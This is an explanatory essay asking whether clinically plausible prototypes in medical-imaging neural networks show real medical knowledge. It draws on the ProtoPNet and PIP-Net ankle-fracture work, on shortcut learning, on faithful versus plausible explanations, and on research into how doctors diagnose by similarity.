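# Do Clinically Sensible Prototypes Show That a Model Has Learned Medical Knowledge?

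## What is claimed when a model's explanation looks clinically sensible?

A prototype network is a neural network that diagnoses a patient by how strongly parts of their image or recording match stored reference patterns, called prototypes. It can also display the matches, so that a doctor sees a region of the new X-ray next to the stored example it resembles. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, most of them from 2024 or later. Of the 101 studies they analysed in detail, 26 offer the matching parts or cases as an explanation of the result. Many of the 486 use prototypes for other purposes.

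Such explanations often look medically sound. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained a network on ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Each X-ray was labelled only as fracture or no fracture, with no information about the location or type of the break. After training, the prototype that occurred most often consistently located breaks in the fibula, the thinner of the two lower-leg bones. Its patches corresponded to Weber type B, the most common type in a standard scheme that classifies these fractures by their height on the bone. A trauma surgeon from the hospital contributed expert knowledge to the comparison.

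Nauta and colleagues concluded that the network's decision making is "in line with medical classification standards". They report that most of the places where prototypes occur are medically relevant, and that a few, such as soft tissue at the top of the foot, seem to have no medical relevance. A reader could easily go further than they do and infer that, because the explanation looks like a doctor's reasoning, the model has learned what the doctor knows. Whether that is true depends on what the network responds to, which a picture of a patch may not reveal.

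### Labels, signs and shortcuts

A neural classifier is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values to turn an input, here an image, into a score for each possible answer. Developers train it on examples that already have answers, called training labels, and adjust the values until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier can use any pattern that helps reproduce the labels, because nothing in this procedure requires the pattern to make medical sense.

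The labels can also be crude. In the ankle data, they came from administrative codes for "ankle fracture" and "ankle distortion". Each code covered a whole examination, usually several X-rays from different angles. Nauta and colleagues gave every image the label of its examination, so an image can have the label "fracture" even if the break is hard to see from that angle.

The network turns each part of an image into a list of numbers. The space of all such lists is its latent space, and the network treats two image parts as similar when their lists are close together there. A prototype is a reference pattern in that space. Clinicians can't interpret a list of numbers, so developers usually show a prototype as a patch of a training image that matches it well. The similarity score measures how closely a part of the new case matches the prototype in latent space. Networks that classify cases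 from these scores are called part-prototype networks. Examples include ProtoPNet and the network Nauta and colleagues used on the ankles, PIP-Net.

Doctors hope the patch shows a diagnostic sign, a finding they recognise as evidence for a condition. A spiculated (spiky) margin, for example, is a sign of cancer in a breast mass. But the patch may show a confounder, something that goes along with the diagnosis in the data but is neither the disease nor a sign of it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show a drain. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a treatment device becomes correlated with the disease label and a network can wrongly learn the device as a feature of the disease. Such a network will score well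 on this kind of data, but it will tend to miss patients with a collapsed lung who have no drain yet and still need the diagnosis.

A model that relies on a confounder instead of the sign is using a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that researchers often use "confounder" and "shortcut" interchangeably, along with "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behavior". It helps to distinguish the first two because a confounder is a property of the data, and a model may ignore it.

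Some confounders are easy to see once someone thinks to look. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings in photographs of moles and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, as well as less visible confounders such as the make of the scanner. It also cites work in which networks exploited cues that are not obvious to people. Such cues make it hard to judge a prototype by eye, because the patch may contain both a valid clinical sign and a cue that no clinician could pick out.

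### Plausible and faithful are different things

An explanation can be judged on plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what clinicians expect, or on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in an early and much-cited paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), and warned that confusing the two is dangerous. Their worst case was an explanation that convinces people but is wrong about the model.

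An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a hypothetical classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones using the patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap, a colour overlay marking the regions that influenced the result, would highlight the printed text. No radiologist would accept this as a reason for a diagnosis, but it accurately shows what the classifier relies on and so helps expose the fault.

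The reverse case, a plausible explanation that misstates what the model used, is harder to catch. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Language models then turned a breakdown of each prediction into a written report for clinicians. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records and withheld costly tests, including amyloid brain scans and spinal-fluid measurements, from the prediction model in every combination. Without special instructions, the openly available language models acknowledged the missing tests only 48% of the time, and some reports cited a missing test as evidence. Because amyloid is one of the markers that define the disease, a sentence that bases a dementia forecast on an amyloid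 scan is plausible even when the model had no scan.

Researchers also measure plausibility and faithfulness differently. They usually measure plausibility by computing how much the highlighted region overlaps the region an expert would mark. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) examines this practice critically. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or its input and observe the effect. Kamalov restored the withheld tests and recomputed the prediction, which showed whether a report was right about the effect of ordering them, something that could not be learned from reading the reports alone.

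Much of the published evidence for explanations shows only that they are plausible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field led by Meike Nauta, who also led the ankle study, describes a common practice of showing a few reasonable-looking examples, possibly cherry-picked. Such examples have face validity, meaning that they seem right on inspection, but inspection cannot separate a correct explanation from a merely convincing one. Often the person who finds the examples convincing is not a doctor. In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (2022), Chen, Gomez and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of medical-imaging models meant to be transparent and found that only three had evaluated the model with its intended users. The ankle study did better than most by involving a surgeon.

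A prototype network uses its similarity scores to calculate its output, so no second program has to guess at the reasons afterwards. This is a real advantage over the dementia reports. However, the score is computed from a list of numbers, while the clinician sees a patch that may be a poor guide to what those numbers encode. Le and colleagues state that displaying a prototype guarantees neither that the evidence is faithful nor that it is clinically meaningful.

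The inference therefore needs explanations that are clinically valid, meaning that they are faithful to the model and name a real diagnostic sign that the model uses as clinicians do. The heatmap over the printed text fails this standard because printed text is not a sign of disease. The dementia report fails because the model never had the scan. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes explanations that are meaningful to a user from those that are faithful to the model, true, or valid within the domain.

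Regulators and test developers use "clinical validity" to mean something else. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary defines it as the predictive value of a test for a clinical outcome, which depends mainly on how many people with the condition the test picks up and how many people without it the test clears. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices* (2026) uses "clinical performance" for much the same idea, that the results must correlate with the condition in the people for whom the test is meant. Neither definition concerns explanations. On a ward where nearly every patient with a collapsed lung already has a chest drain, a network that identifies collapsed lungs by detecting drains could have respectable clinical validity in this sense even if its explanation made no clinical sense.

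### What "has learned medical knowledge" can mean

The claim that the ankle network has learned medical knowledge can mean at least four things, each stronger than the last. Evidence for a weaker version does not automatically support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the network separates the labels on data like its training data. To support it, developers need to test the network on unseen cases from the same source. Nauta and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the ankle data for testing and kept all images from each examination on the same side of the split. The network classified 77.3% of the test images correctly. Answering "fracture" every time would have scored about 58%, the share of fracture images in the test set. So the network learned something associated with the labels, but its score doesn't show what. *Beyond Classification* (2026) states that medical models can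 perform very well on familiar data without learning the true pathological evidence.

A stronger claim is that the network responds to the diagnostic sign itself. A recognisable patch seems most helpful as evidence for this claim, but it can mislead, since a patch that contains a fracture also contains bone edges, soft tissue and whatever else was in that corner of the image. The evidence has to separate the effect of the sign from the effects of what appears alongside it. One way is to remove the fracture line from the image, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the similarity score and the diagnosis change. Another is to collect cases in which the sign and the confounder occur separately, such as collapsed lungs without drains and drains in lungs that have since re-expanded. Le and colleagues include tests of the first kind in a five-level scheme for evaluating prototype explanations.

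The third claim is that the network uses the sign as the clinical criterion does. Even a network that responds to the sign may use it in a way no doctor would. Clinical criteria specify which diagnosis a sign supports, how its severity is graded, and when exceptions apply. A spiculated (spiky) margin is evidence of cancer, so a network that counted it towards a benign result would be using it wrongly. Radiologists also give a spiculated margin less weight at the site of an old operation, because scars can look similar. Supporting the third claim requires cases that experts have graded by severity, cases in which the exceptions apply, and a check on how each prototype's score contributes to the diagnosis.

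The ankle prototype shows why resemblance to a textbook category is not enough to show medical knowledge. The prototype matches Weber type B fractures, but it also responds to type C fractures, with a lower score. Type C fractures lie higher on the fibula and are usually less stable, so the score does not track severity. It seems to track similarity to type B. This is not a fault, because the network only had to detect whether there was a fracture. But the match with type B alone is weak evidence that the network has learned the Weber scheme, because the scheme consists largely of the differences between its types.

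The strongest claim is that the network would keep using the sign at a new hospital, with different scanners, patients, and habits of taking and labelling images, just as a doctor who knows what a fracture looks like still knows it after moving. There is little published evidence on this. Le and colleagues found that only four of the 26 studies with explicit explanations report results on data from a source outside the training set.

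Accuracy at a second hospital would not be enough by itself to confirm or refute the strongest claim. A network that relies on chest drains may stay accurate because doctors there also use drains, while a network that relies on the right sign may become less accurate because the new images are blurrier. To support the strongest claim, researchers would have to repeat the tests of the sign and of the criterion on the new hospital's patients, including enough patients without the old confounders.

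## How does a prototype network reach a diagnosis?

ProtoPNet was the first part-prototype network, and many later designs are variations on it. Chen, Li and colleagues built it in *This Looks Like That* (2018) to identify bird species and car models from photographs. They took the idea partly from medicine, where radiologists compare a suspected tumour with images of typical tumours. But ProtoPNet contains no medical rules. To diagnose breast masses, developers train the same design on mammograms (breast X-rays) that already have a diagnosis.

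### From an image to a probability

The image first goes through an encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers. In the bird experiments, the encoder takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and produces a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Each position holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1, called a patch vector. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so the vector in the top left position describes roughly the top left of the picture.

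A prototype in ProtoPNet is a vector of the same length as each patch vector. The network compares it with all 49 patch vectors by squared distance, d². It subtracts one vector from the other number by number, squares each difference and adds the squares. If vectors had only three numbers, a patch of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a prototype of (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) would differ by 0.4, −0.2 and 0, so d² would be 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2.

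A formula then converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ε is a very small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is highest when the patch and prototype coincide. As they move apart, it falls steeply at first, then flattens towards zero and never becomes negative.

Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, one for each position in the grid, and ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a score of 6.499 between the bird's head and one of that species' prototypes, and 4.392 between its wing and another. Keeping only the best match lets the network find a pattern anywhere in the image, but it discards the number of matches, so an eye with one deposit under the retina and an eye with ten could get the same score.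 In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues instead averaged the five best matches in a network that detects such deposits, known as drusen.

In the last step, a linear layer computes a total for each possible diagnosis by multiplying every prototype's similarity score by a weight and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these totals into probabilities that sum to 1.

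### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a network classifies a breast mass as malignant or benign using one prototype for each diagnosis. Chen and colleagues used ten per class, so a real network with two diagnoses might have twenty. The constant ε is 0.0001. On a new mammogram, the patch closest to the malignant prototype has a d² of 0.2, and the patch closest to the benign prototype has a d² of 2. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and −0.5 for the other.

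| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Added to malignant score | Added to benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.2 | 1.79 | +1.79 | −0.90 |
| Benign | 2 | 0.41 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| Total | | | 1.59 | −0.49 |

Softmax converts totals of 1.59 and −0.49 into a malignancy probability of about 0.89.

The result depends heavily on small distances. If the d² between the best patch and the malignant prototype were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the similarity would rise from 1.79 to 3.93 and the probability from 0.89 to 0.995.

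In this small network, the probability depends only on the difference between the two similarity scores, so it doesn't measure how well the image matches either prototype. A mammogram that closely matches both, with scores of 5.39 and 4.00, would also get a probability of about 0.89. An image that resembles neither, with d² values of 20 and 22, would get a malignancy probability of about 0.50. A reader could mistake it for a borderline mass when it might not be a mammogram at all. Clinicians therefore need to see the similarity scores as well as the probability.

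### How training sets the prototypes

At the start of training, the prototypes are meaningless vectors. The developers adjust them together with the encoder to reduce a total loss, which has three terms.

The classification term is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label. The clustering term is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over all training images. Reducing it pulls at least one patch of every malignant image towards a malignant prototype. The separation term is the same average calculated with prototypes of the other classes and given a minus sign, so reducing it pushes the patches of malignant images away from the benign prototypes.

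During this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the weights at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others. If a patch of a benign image comes close to a malignant prototype, the benign score drops and the classification term grows. This encourages each prototype to represent something common in its own class and rare elsewhere.

All three terms depend only on the images and their labels. If a hospital places a marker only on suspicious masses, a malignant prototype that represents the marker would therefore lower the total loss, just as one that represents a spiculated margin would. Chen and colleagues describe an automatic check that removes some unhelpful prototypes, those whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. These prototypes usually show background. The check would keep the marker prototype, because nearly all of its nearest patches would come from malignant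 images.

### Projection onto real patches

After this first stage, a prototype is a point in latent space that usually does not match any actual image, so there is nothing to show a clinician. An earlier network that Chen and colleagues cite had a decoder, a second network that draws a picture from the vector, but it failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet uses projection instead. The developers search the training images of the prototype's own class for the patch vector nearest to the prototype, then replace the prototype with that vector, so that every prototype represents a real patch of a training image.

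This rules out one kind of misleading explanation, in which the picture only approximates the prototype used in the calculation. However, "its own class" refers to the label of the whole image. A mammogram labelled malignant consists mostly of healthy tissue, and projection can select a patch from any part of it. A "malignant prototype" therefore comes from an image labelled malignant and counts towards that diagnosis, but the patch itself may contain no tumour.

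Moving a prototype also changes the scores, but Chen and colleagues proved that an image's classification stays the same under certain conditions. The network must have classified the image correctly before projection, and projection must move the prototypes only a little compared with their distance from the image's own patches. Some further conditions apply, and the top score must lead the runner-up by a large enough margin. The required margin grows with the number of prototypes, and is about 14 points for ten prototypes per class. An image with a smaller lead may well keep its classification, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

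In a final stage, the developers freeze the encoder and the prototypes and adjust only the weights. They add a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is malignant because it does not look benign". In the worked example, setting those weights to exactly zero would give totals of 1.79 and 0.41 and lower the malignancy probability from 0.89 to 0.80. The patches and their similarity scores would stay the same, so a complete explanation has to include the weights as well as the matching patches.

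### How a vector becomes a picture

To display a prototype, the software runs the prototype's source image through the network again and takes the 49 similarity scores between the prototype and the image's patches. These scores form a 7 × 7 map, which the software enlarges to the size of the image by filling in values between the grid positions, a step called upsampling. The heatmap is this enlarged map laid over the image in colour. The displayed patch is the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose value is in the top 5%. The software repeats the procedure on the new patient's image to find the region that supposedly looks like the prototype.

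Upsampling makes the map look more precise than it is. A heatmap of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values, but only 49 come from the comparison with the prototype, and the rest are interpolated. Each grid position covers a square about 32 pixels wide. If the coloured area seems to follow the edge of a mass closely, the smoothing may be the reason.

The 5% rule also has odd effects. The top pixels form a patch of roughly 50 × 50 pixels if they lie together, but if they lie in separate places, the rectangle has to span everything in between. When Djoumessi and colleagues applied the rule to retinal scans, it usually produced large boxes around the whole retina, both for ProtoPNet and for their own network. And because every map has a top 5%, the software draws a box even when the match is very poor.

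A small box can leave out part of the image area the network used, because a single patch vector from ResNet-50, a common encoder, can depend on an area of 427 × 427 pixels.

### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

The clustering term draws images with the same label towards the same prototypes, even if they have nothing visible in common. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with cartoons that have one label if they contain a sun or a dog and another if they contain neither. ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, because it can predict the label without telling them apart. Similarly, if a medical dataset labels both fractures and metal screws "abnormal", the model could learn one prototype for both.

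PIP-Net, which the ankle study used, avoids this by learning its prototypes before training on any labels. Each number in a patch vector stands for one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. Softmax makes the numbers in a patch vector sum to 1, so a value near 1 means the network has assigned that patch almost entirely to one prototype. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, describes the prototypes as competing at each location. Its version of PIP-Net has 768 prototypes, one for each number in the encoder's patch vectors.

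The first training stage uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns by comparing versions of images instead of predicting labels. The developers make two versions of each training image by altering its colour, brightness or sharpness and cropping it slightly. An alignment term rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both versions. The network could satisfy this term alone by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype, so another term requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of training images. Nauta and colleagues chose alterations that leave the two versions looking alike to a person, which builds some human judgement of similarity into the training.

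The alignment term trains the network to treat a patch as the same after its brightness changes, but not to recognise which differences matter to a doctor. It also doesn't directly prevent two different-looking patches from sharing a prototype. It could make diagnosis worse where brightness itself is a sign of disease, as it often is on an X-ray.

The developers first use the labels in the second stage, when they train the linear layer and fine-tune the prototypes. PIP-Net takes each prototype's highest value over the whole image as its presence score, a number between 0 and 1. Like ProtoPNet, it multiplies this score by a weight for each diagnosis and adds up the products, but its weights can't be negative, so a prototype can never count against a diagnosis. Training also pushes most weights to zero, which makes the result resemble a short scoring sheet. Nauta and colleagues report that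 only 29 prototypes in the trained ankle network had nonzero weights, and that a typical test image contained two or three of them. ProtoPNet's explanations are much longer because each bird prediction uses 2,000 prototypes.

Suppose an ankle X-ray has presence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 for three prototypes. The first has a weight of 2 for "fracture", the second has a weight of 1 for "fracture", and the third has no weight for either answer. The fracture score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the score for "no fracture" is zero. The third prototype, which might be a letter in the corner of the film, is clearly present but doesn't affect either score.

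After training, PIP-Net leaves out the softmax that would turn its totals into probabilities, so all the totals can be close to zero, which amounts to abstaining. For an image unlike anything in the training data, the two-prototype network in the worked example would give about 50% for each diagnosis, while PIP-Net would give about zero for both. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the cat and dog pictures, it wrongly accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures.

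Abstention works less well the more an unfamiliar image resembles the familiar ones. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows a water buffalo that received low but nonzero scores because it somewhat resembles a black breed of dog. The unfamiliar cases that matter in a hospital are probably similar. If a network trained on ankle fractures were given an X-ray of an ankle with a bone tumour, parts of the image would still look like a normal or a broken ankle, and the network could produce a confident total from those parts.

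*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that PIP-Net doesn't need projection because it has no prototype vectors. In ProtoPNet, the displayed patch supplied the vector that the network uses as its prototype. PIP-Net instead displays the patches with the highest presence scores, often the top ten, as examples of a prototype that may also respond to other things in lower-scoring patches. A rare prototype may have fewer than ten good matches, in which case weaker ones fill the remaining places.

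Developers have used both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on medical images, and *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compares them on mammograms. Their scores are on different scales, since a PIP-Net presence score can't exceed 1, while a ProtoPNet similarity can reach 9.2 if ε is 0.0001. A score of 0.9 would be nearly perfect in PIP-Net and weak in ProtoPNet, so a clinician can't judge a score without knowing which design produced it. *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging* (De Santi, Piparo and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant called XProtoNet, which measures the angle between vectors instead of the distance and learns how large an area each prototype should cover.

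### Parts, whole cases and recordings

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net are part-based, which means they explain a result by pointing to regions of the image. Other networks, which Le and colleagues call case-based, compare the whole new case with whole stored cases. A whole-case match shows the clinician that two patients are similar, but not in what respect. Two chest X-rays might be close in latent space because both show pneumonia, or because both patients are elderly and were lying down. A part-based match at least narrows the similarity to a region of the image.

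Some findings, however, have no single location. This is clearest in recordings such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity over time. An irregular rhythm shows only over a series of beats, so a prototype for it needs to cover a long stretch of the recording. A short segment is enough for an abnormal wave shape, which can show in a single beat.

In an early use of the approach on ECGs, *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) applied a network called ProSeNet to a public collection of heartbeats from patients with arrhythmias. After the developers removed the prototypes with small weights, 23 remained, each displayed as the trace of a heartbeat. These are whole-case prototypes in the sense that the network received one heartbeat at a time, although a heartbeat is only a small part of a patient's recording.

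*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent projection-based networks for ECGs, electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and sound. Its own method can compare whole recordings or segments. The method learns a set of prototypes from unlabelled ECGs, assigns them to diagnoses, then projects each one onto a real recording with that diagnosis. The last two steps need labels, but with as few as 256 labelled recordings the method outperformed networks that had learned their prototypes from labels.

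In the unlabelled stage, ProtoSSL treats different ECGs from the same patient as versions of the same thing, much as PIP-Net treats two versions of an image. This favours prototypes that capture whatever stays constant in a patient. A chronic heart condition does, but so may the patient's build, which also affects an ECG. Learning without labels keeps label errors from affecting the prototypes, but it doesn't ensure that they represent medical features.

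### What the design guarantees

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net compute each final score by multiplying similarity scores by known weights and adding the results. Anyone with those numbers can recompute the final score, and two patients with identical similarity scores get the same diagnosis. A text marker or a fracture line can therefore change the diagnosis only by changing at least one similarity score. This is why Chen and colleagues can say that their model actually uses its explanations in classification.

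The guarantee holds only if the prediction depends on the similarity scores alone. Le and colleagues note that some networks have a second branch that contributes to the prediction without using the prototypes, so the matches account for only part of the result. They also argue that interpretability depends on how developers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and check them, and that comparison with prototypes does not in itself make a model easier to interpret than an ordinary linear classifier.

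The guarantee also covers only the steps after the similarity scores are computed. Chen and colleagues reason that a high score means a patch is very close to the prototype in latent space, and that the image therefore contains a similar concept. The first inference follows from the formula, but the second is a claim about the encoder, which has millions of adjustable values and no formula that a clinician could check.

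The second half can fail. Suppose that most of the malignant mammograms in a training set came from one make of scanner. The encoder could encode that scanner's image texture in the patch vector nearest the mass, which would lower the classification, clustering and separation loss terms just as a real sign of cancer would. Projection would select a patch with a mass in it, the box would frame the mass, and the scores would add up correctly, but the similarity score would depend on the scanner's texture.

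Chen and colleagues supported the second half of their argument by looking up the patches nearest to several prototypes. For one prototype, these patches all showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses. The same check on the invented mammography network would find patches that all show breast masses.

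## Why might a prototype that matches a textbook sign count as evidence?

A prototype that looks like a diagnostic sign could make it more likely that the network uses the sign, though it doesn't prove this. Doctors recognise many diseases by their likeness to earlier cases, so a network that compares cases may be doing part of what a doctor does. In the ankle study, the developers gave the network no information about where or how the bones had broken, so they did not build in the match with a surgical classification.

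### Doctors also diagnose by likeness

In the 1970s, researchers watched experienced doctors and students work through cases, but found no way of reasoning that set the experts apart. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that people at every level formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathered information to test them, though the experts' hypotheses were better. Success on one problem also poorly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Researchers therefore turned from how doctors reason to what they know and how their memory organises it.

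The psychologist Eleanor Rosch used "prototype" in a different sense from the one in network design, to mean the clearest examples of a category as opposed to its less typical members. *The Cognitive Structure of Medical Knowledge* (Bordage, 1982) tested whether doctors' categories of disease work this way, in four experiments with 100 medical students and 77 general practitioners. When the doctors listed the features of six disorders in each of 14 categories, only three categories had any feature that all six disorders shared. Most features belonged to one or two disorders.

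In another experiment, participants marked statements such as "Diabetes mellitus is a kind of endocrine disorder" as true or false. Doctors took an average of 180 seconds to finish a list featuring typical disorders and 246 seconds for one featuring untypical disorders. They wrongly rejected 3% of the true statements about typical disorders and 18% of those about untypical ones. Only seven doctors completed each list, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the students showed the same pattern.

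Bordage and Rose Zacks, who directed the dissertation, proposed the same idea in a 1984 paper. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* lists it with two other proposals, that doctors store diseases as memories of individual patients or as scripts. Bordage's prototypes are whole diseases, not images. Pneumonia, for example, is more prototypical of respiratory disorders than sinusitis is. The experiments show that doctors find some diseases more typical of a category than others, but they don't show that doctors diagnose a patient by comparing them with a stored case.

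Better evidence for that comes from dermatology. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, showed skin disorders to general practitioners and residents (doctors in specialist training), then tested them on new cases. An earlier case helped more if it looked like the new one than if it was a different-looking case of the same disease, so the help didn't come only from having the disease in mind. The correct diagnosis was always among the options, so a forgotten name can't explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the test came two weeks after the earlier case, and it didn't depend on whether participants gave a quick first impression or argued for several diagnoses before choosing.

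The effect can be large. Norman reports that in a later dermatology study, having seen a similar case before improved residents' accuracy by about 40%. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that similarity to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in studies of this kind.

A ProtoPNet prototype is much like these remembered cases, since it also comes from one real patient. If recognizing likeness to an earlier case is a legitimate part of a dermatologist's skill, it would be odd to dismiss it in a network just because the network can't give a further reason.

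However, likeness to earlier cases can also mislead doctors. Hatala, Norman and Brooks found this in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, when they taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents with example ECGs, each with a short description of the patient. As Norman describes it, half the residents saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw one in an 80-year-old woman. Later they all read the ECG of a 55-year-old banker with a different problem, a block in the heart's electrical wiring. Residents were right 46% of the time when the description didn't match the earlier example and 23% of the time when it did.

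A patient's occupation has no bearing on how to read that ECG. It was in effect a confounder, and the residents used it as a shortcut. So even trained doctors may match a case to an earlier one by the wrong feature. They may also not notice that they are doing so. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) cite evidence that people probably can't observe this kind of matching in themselves.

### What doctors have besides likeness

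Doctors can also fall back on an understanding of how diseases work. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) proposes that students first learn causes, such as how bacteria in the blood infect a heart valve, and then condense this knowledge into illness scripts as they see patients. A script describes who tends to get a disease, how it shows itself and what it leads to, with fairly little about the underlying biology. In this theory, experienced doctors also draw on memories of particular patients, and can return to their knowledge of causes when scripts and memories fail. Scripts remain a standard idea in the field, and *'Tell me what you know'* (Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes them as central to diagnostic expertise.

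An experiment by Schmidt and Boshuizen supports the theory. Twenty people, from novices to experts, thought aloud as they read the signs and symptoms of a patient with acute pancreatitis, then explained the illness in terms of bodily processes. The experts mentioned less biology while thinking aloud, but what they did mention overlapped with their later explanations by 56%, compared with 15% for the novices. Schmidt and Boshuizen conclude that experts still use causal knowledge, but in a condensed form that they can unpack when they need to.

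Norman describes cases in which experts do need to reason from basic science. When specialists faced very difficult kidney cases, they used far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful. Knowing the mechanism also seems to help people remember. In another experiment, participants who had learned why a disease causes its symptoms did no better at first than those who had learned how often each symptom occurs, but a week later they were ahead by about 10%. According to Norman, it is an open question how an expert notices that a case doesn't fit the usual pattern and needs this kind of reasoning.

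High fibula fractures tend to be less stable because they often come with torn ligaments between the two lower-leg bones. A surgeon who knows this can work out what an unusual break is likely to mean. Nothing in the ankle network's similarity scores and weights represents ligaments or stability.

*Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* suggests that residents gradually merge their cases into prototypes and forget the individual details, while experienced teaching doctors also remember borderline cases that don't fit the prototypes, often with the details that ruled a diagnosis in or out.

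Knowledge of such details can protect doctors from being misled by similar-looking cases. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, gave 62 residents in Rotterdam a set of cases, then new ones that resembled some of the earlier cases but had different diagnoses. For example, a patient with coeliac disease might follow one with inflammatory bowel disease. Residents who knew more about which findings distinguish the diseases wrongly repeated the earlier diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in four such cases, compared with 0.97 times for the other residents. Both groups took about the same time, so slower thinking doesn't seem to explain the difference.

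The Rotterdam residents already had this knowledge when they arrived, so it might have come with some other advantage. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 91 residents in Brazil to practise comparing either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, all the residents diagnosed cases of both kinds, some of which followed a misleading lookalike. On those cases, residents who had practised with that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.24 for the others. Without a lookalike, practice made no clear difference.

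The separation term in ProtoPNet's training does something similar, but it can only teach differences between the labels in the training data. The ankle labels distinguished only fractures from sprains, so the network did not have to learn how a fresh break differs from a bone tumour. The network also had only the X-ray, whereas a doctor can find out whether the patient fell, where it hurts and whether they had surgery last year.

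Doctors normally compare a patient with earlier cases when making a diagnosis, which suggests that an explanation of this form could be a good one. It doesn't show whether a particular network compares the right features. The ankle results are more informative about that.

### A fracture pattern from yes-or-no labels

Nauta and colleagues trained the ankle network on 20,835 X-rays, 12,233 of them labelled as fractures. They adapted an encoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs so that it divided each X-ray into a 13 × 13 grid. Of the 29 prototypes that had a nonzero weight after training, eight count towards "fracture" and 21 towards "no fracture".

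Nauta and colleagues describe three of the most important prototypes in detail. One is the fibula prototype that matches Weber B fractures. Another fracture prototype consistently appears at the tip of the medial malleolus, the bony bump on the inside of the ankle, where fractures are common. The third counts towards "no fracture" and appears where the two lower-leg bones meet the talus, the bone below them. It responds only to X-rays taken from the front, and a separate prototype covers the same area from the side. A doctor has good reason to check this joint, because Weber B fractures usually end there and a widened gap between the bones is a known sign of injury.

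The match is impressive because the labels contained so little information. If the developers had outlined every break, or trained the network on clinical criteria, a match with medical categories would mostly show that the training had worked as planned. With only yes-or-no labels, the network could have used many other patterns, yet one of its main prototypes coincides with a category that surgeons drew up for their own purposes. A natural explanation is that the surgeons and the network both respond to the break in the bone. The labels came from doctors' diagnoses, so visible breaks should be among the best predictors of them.

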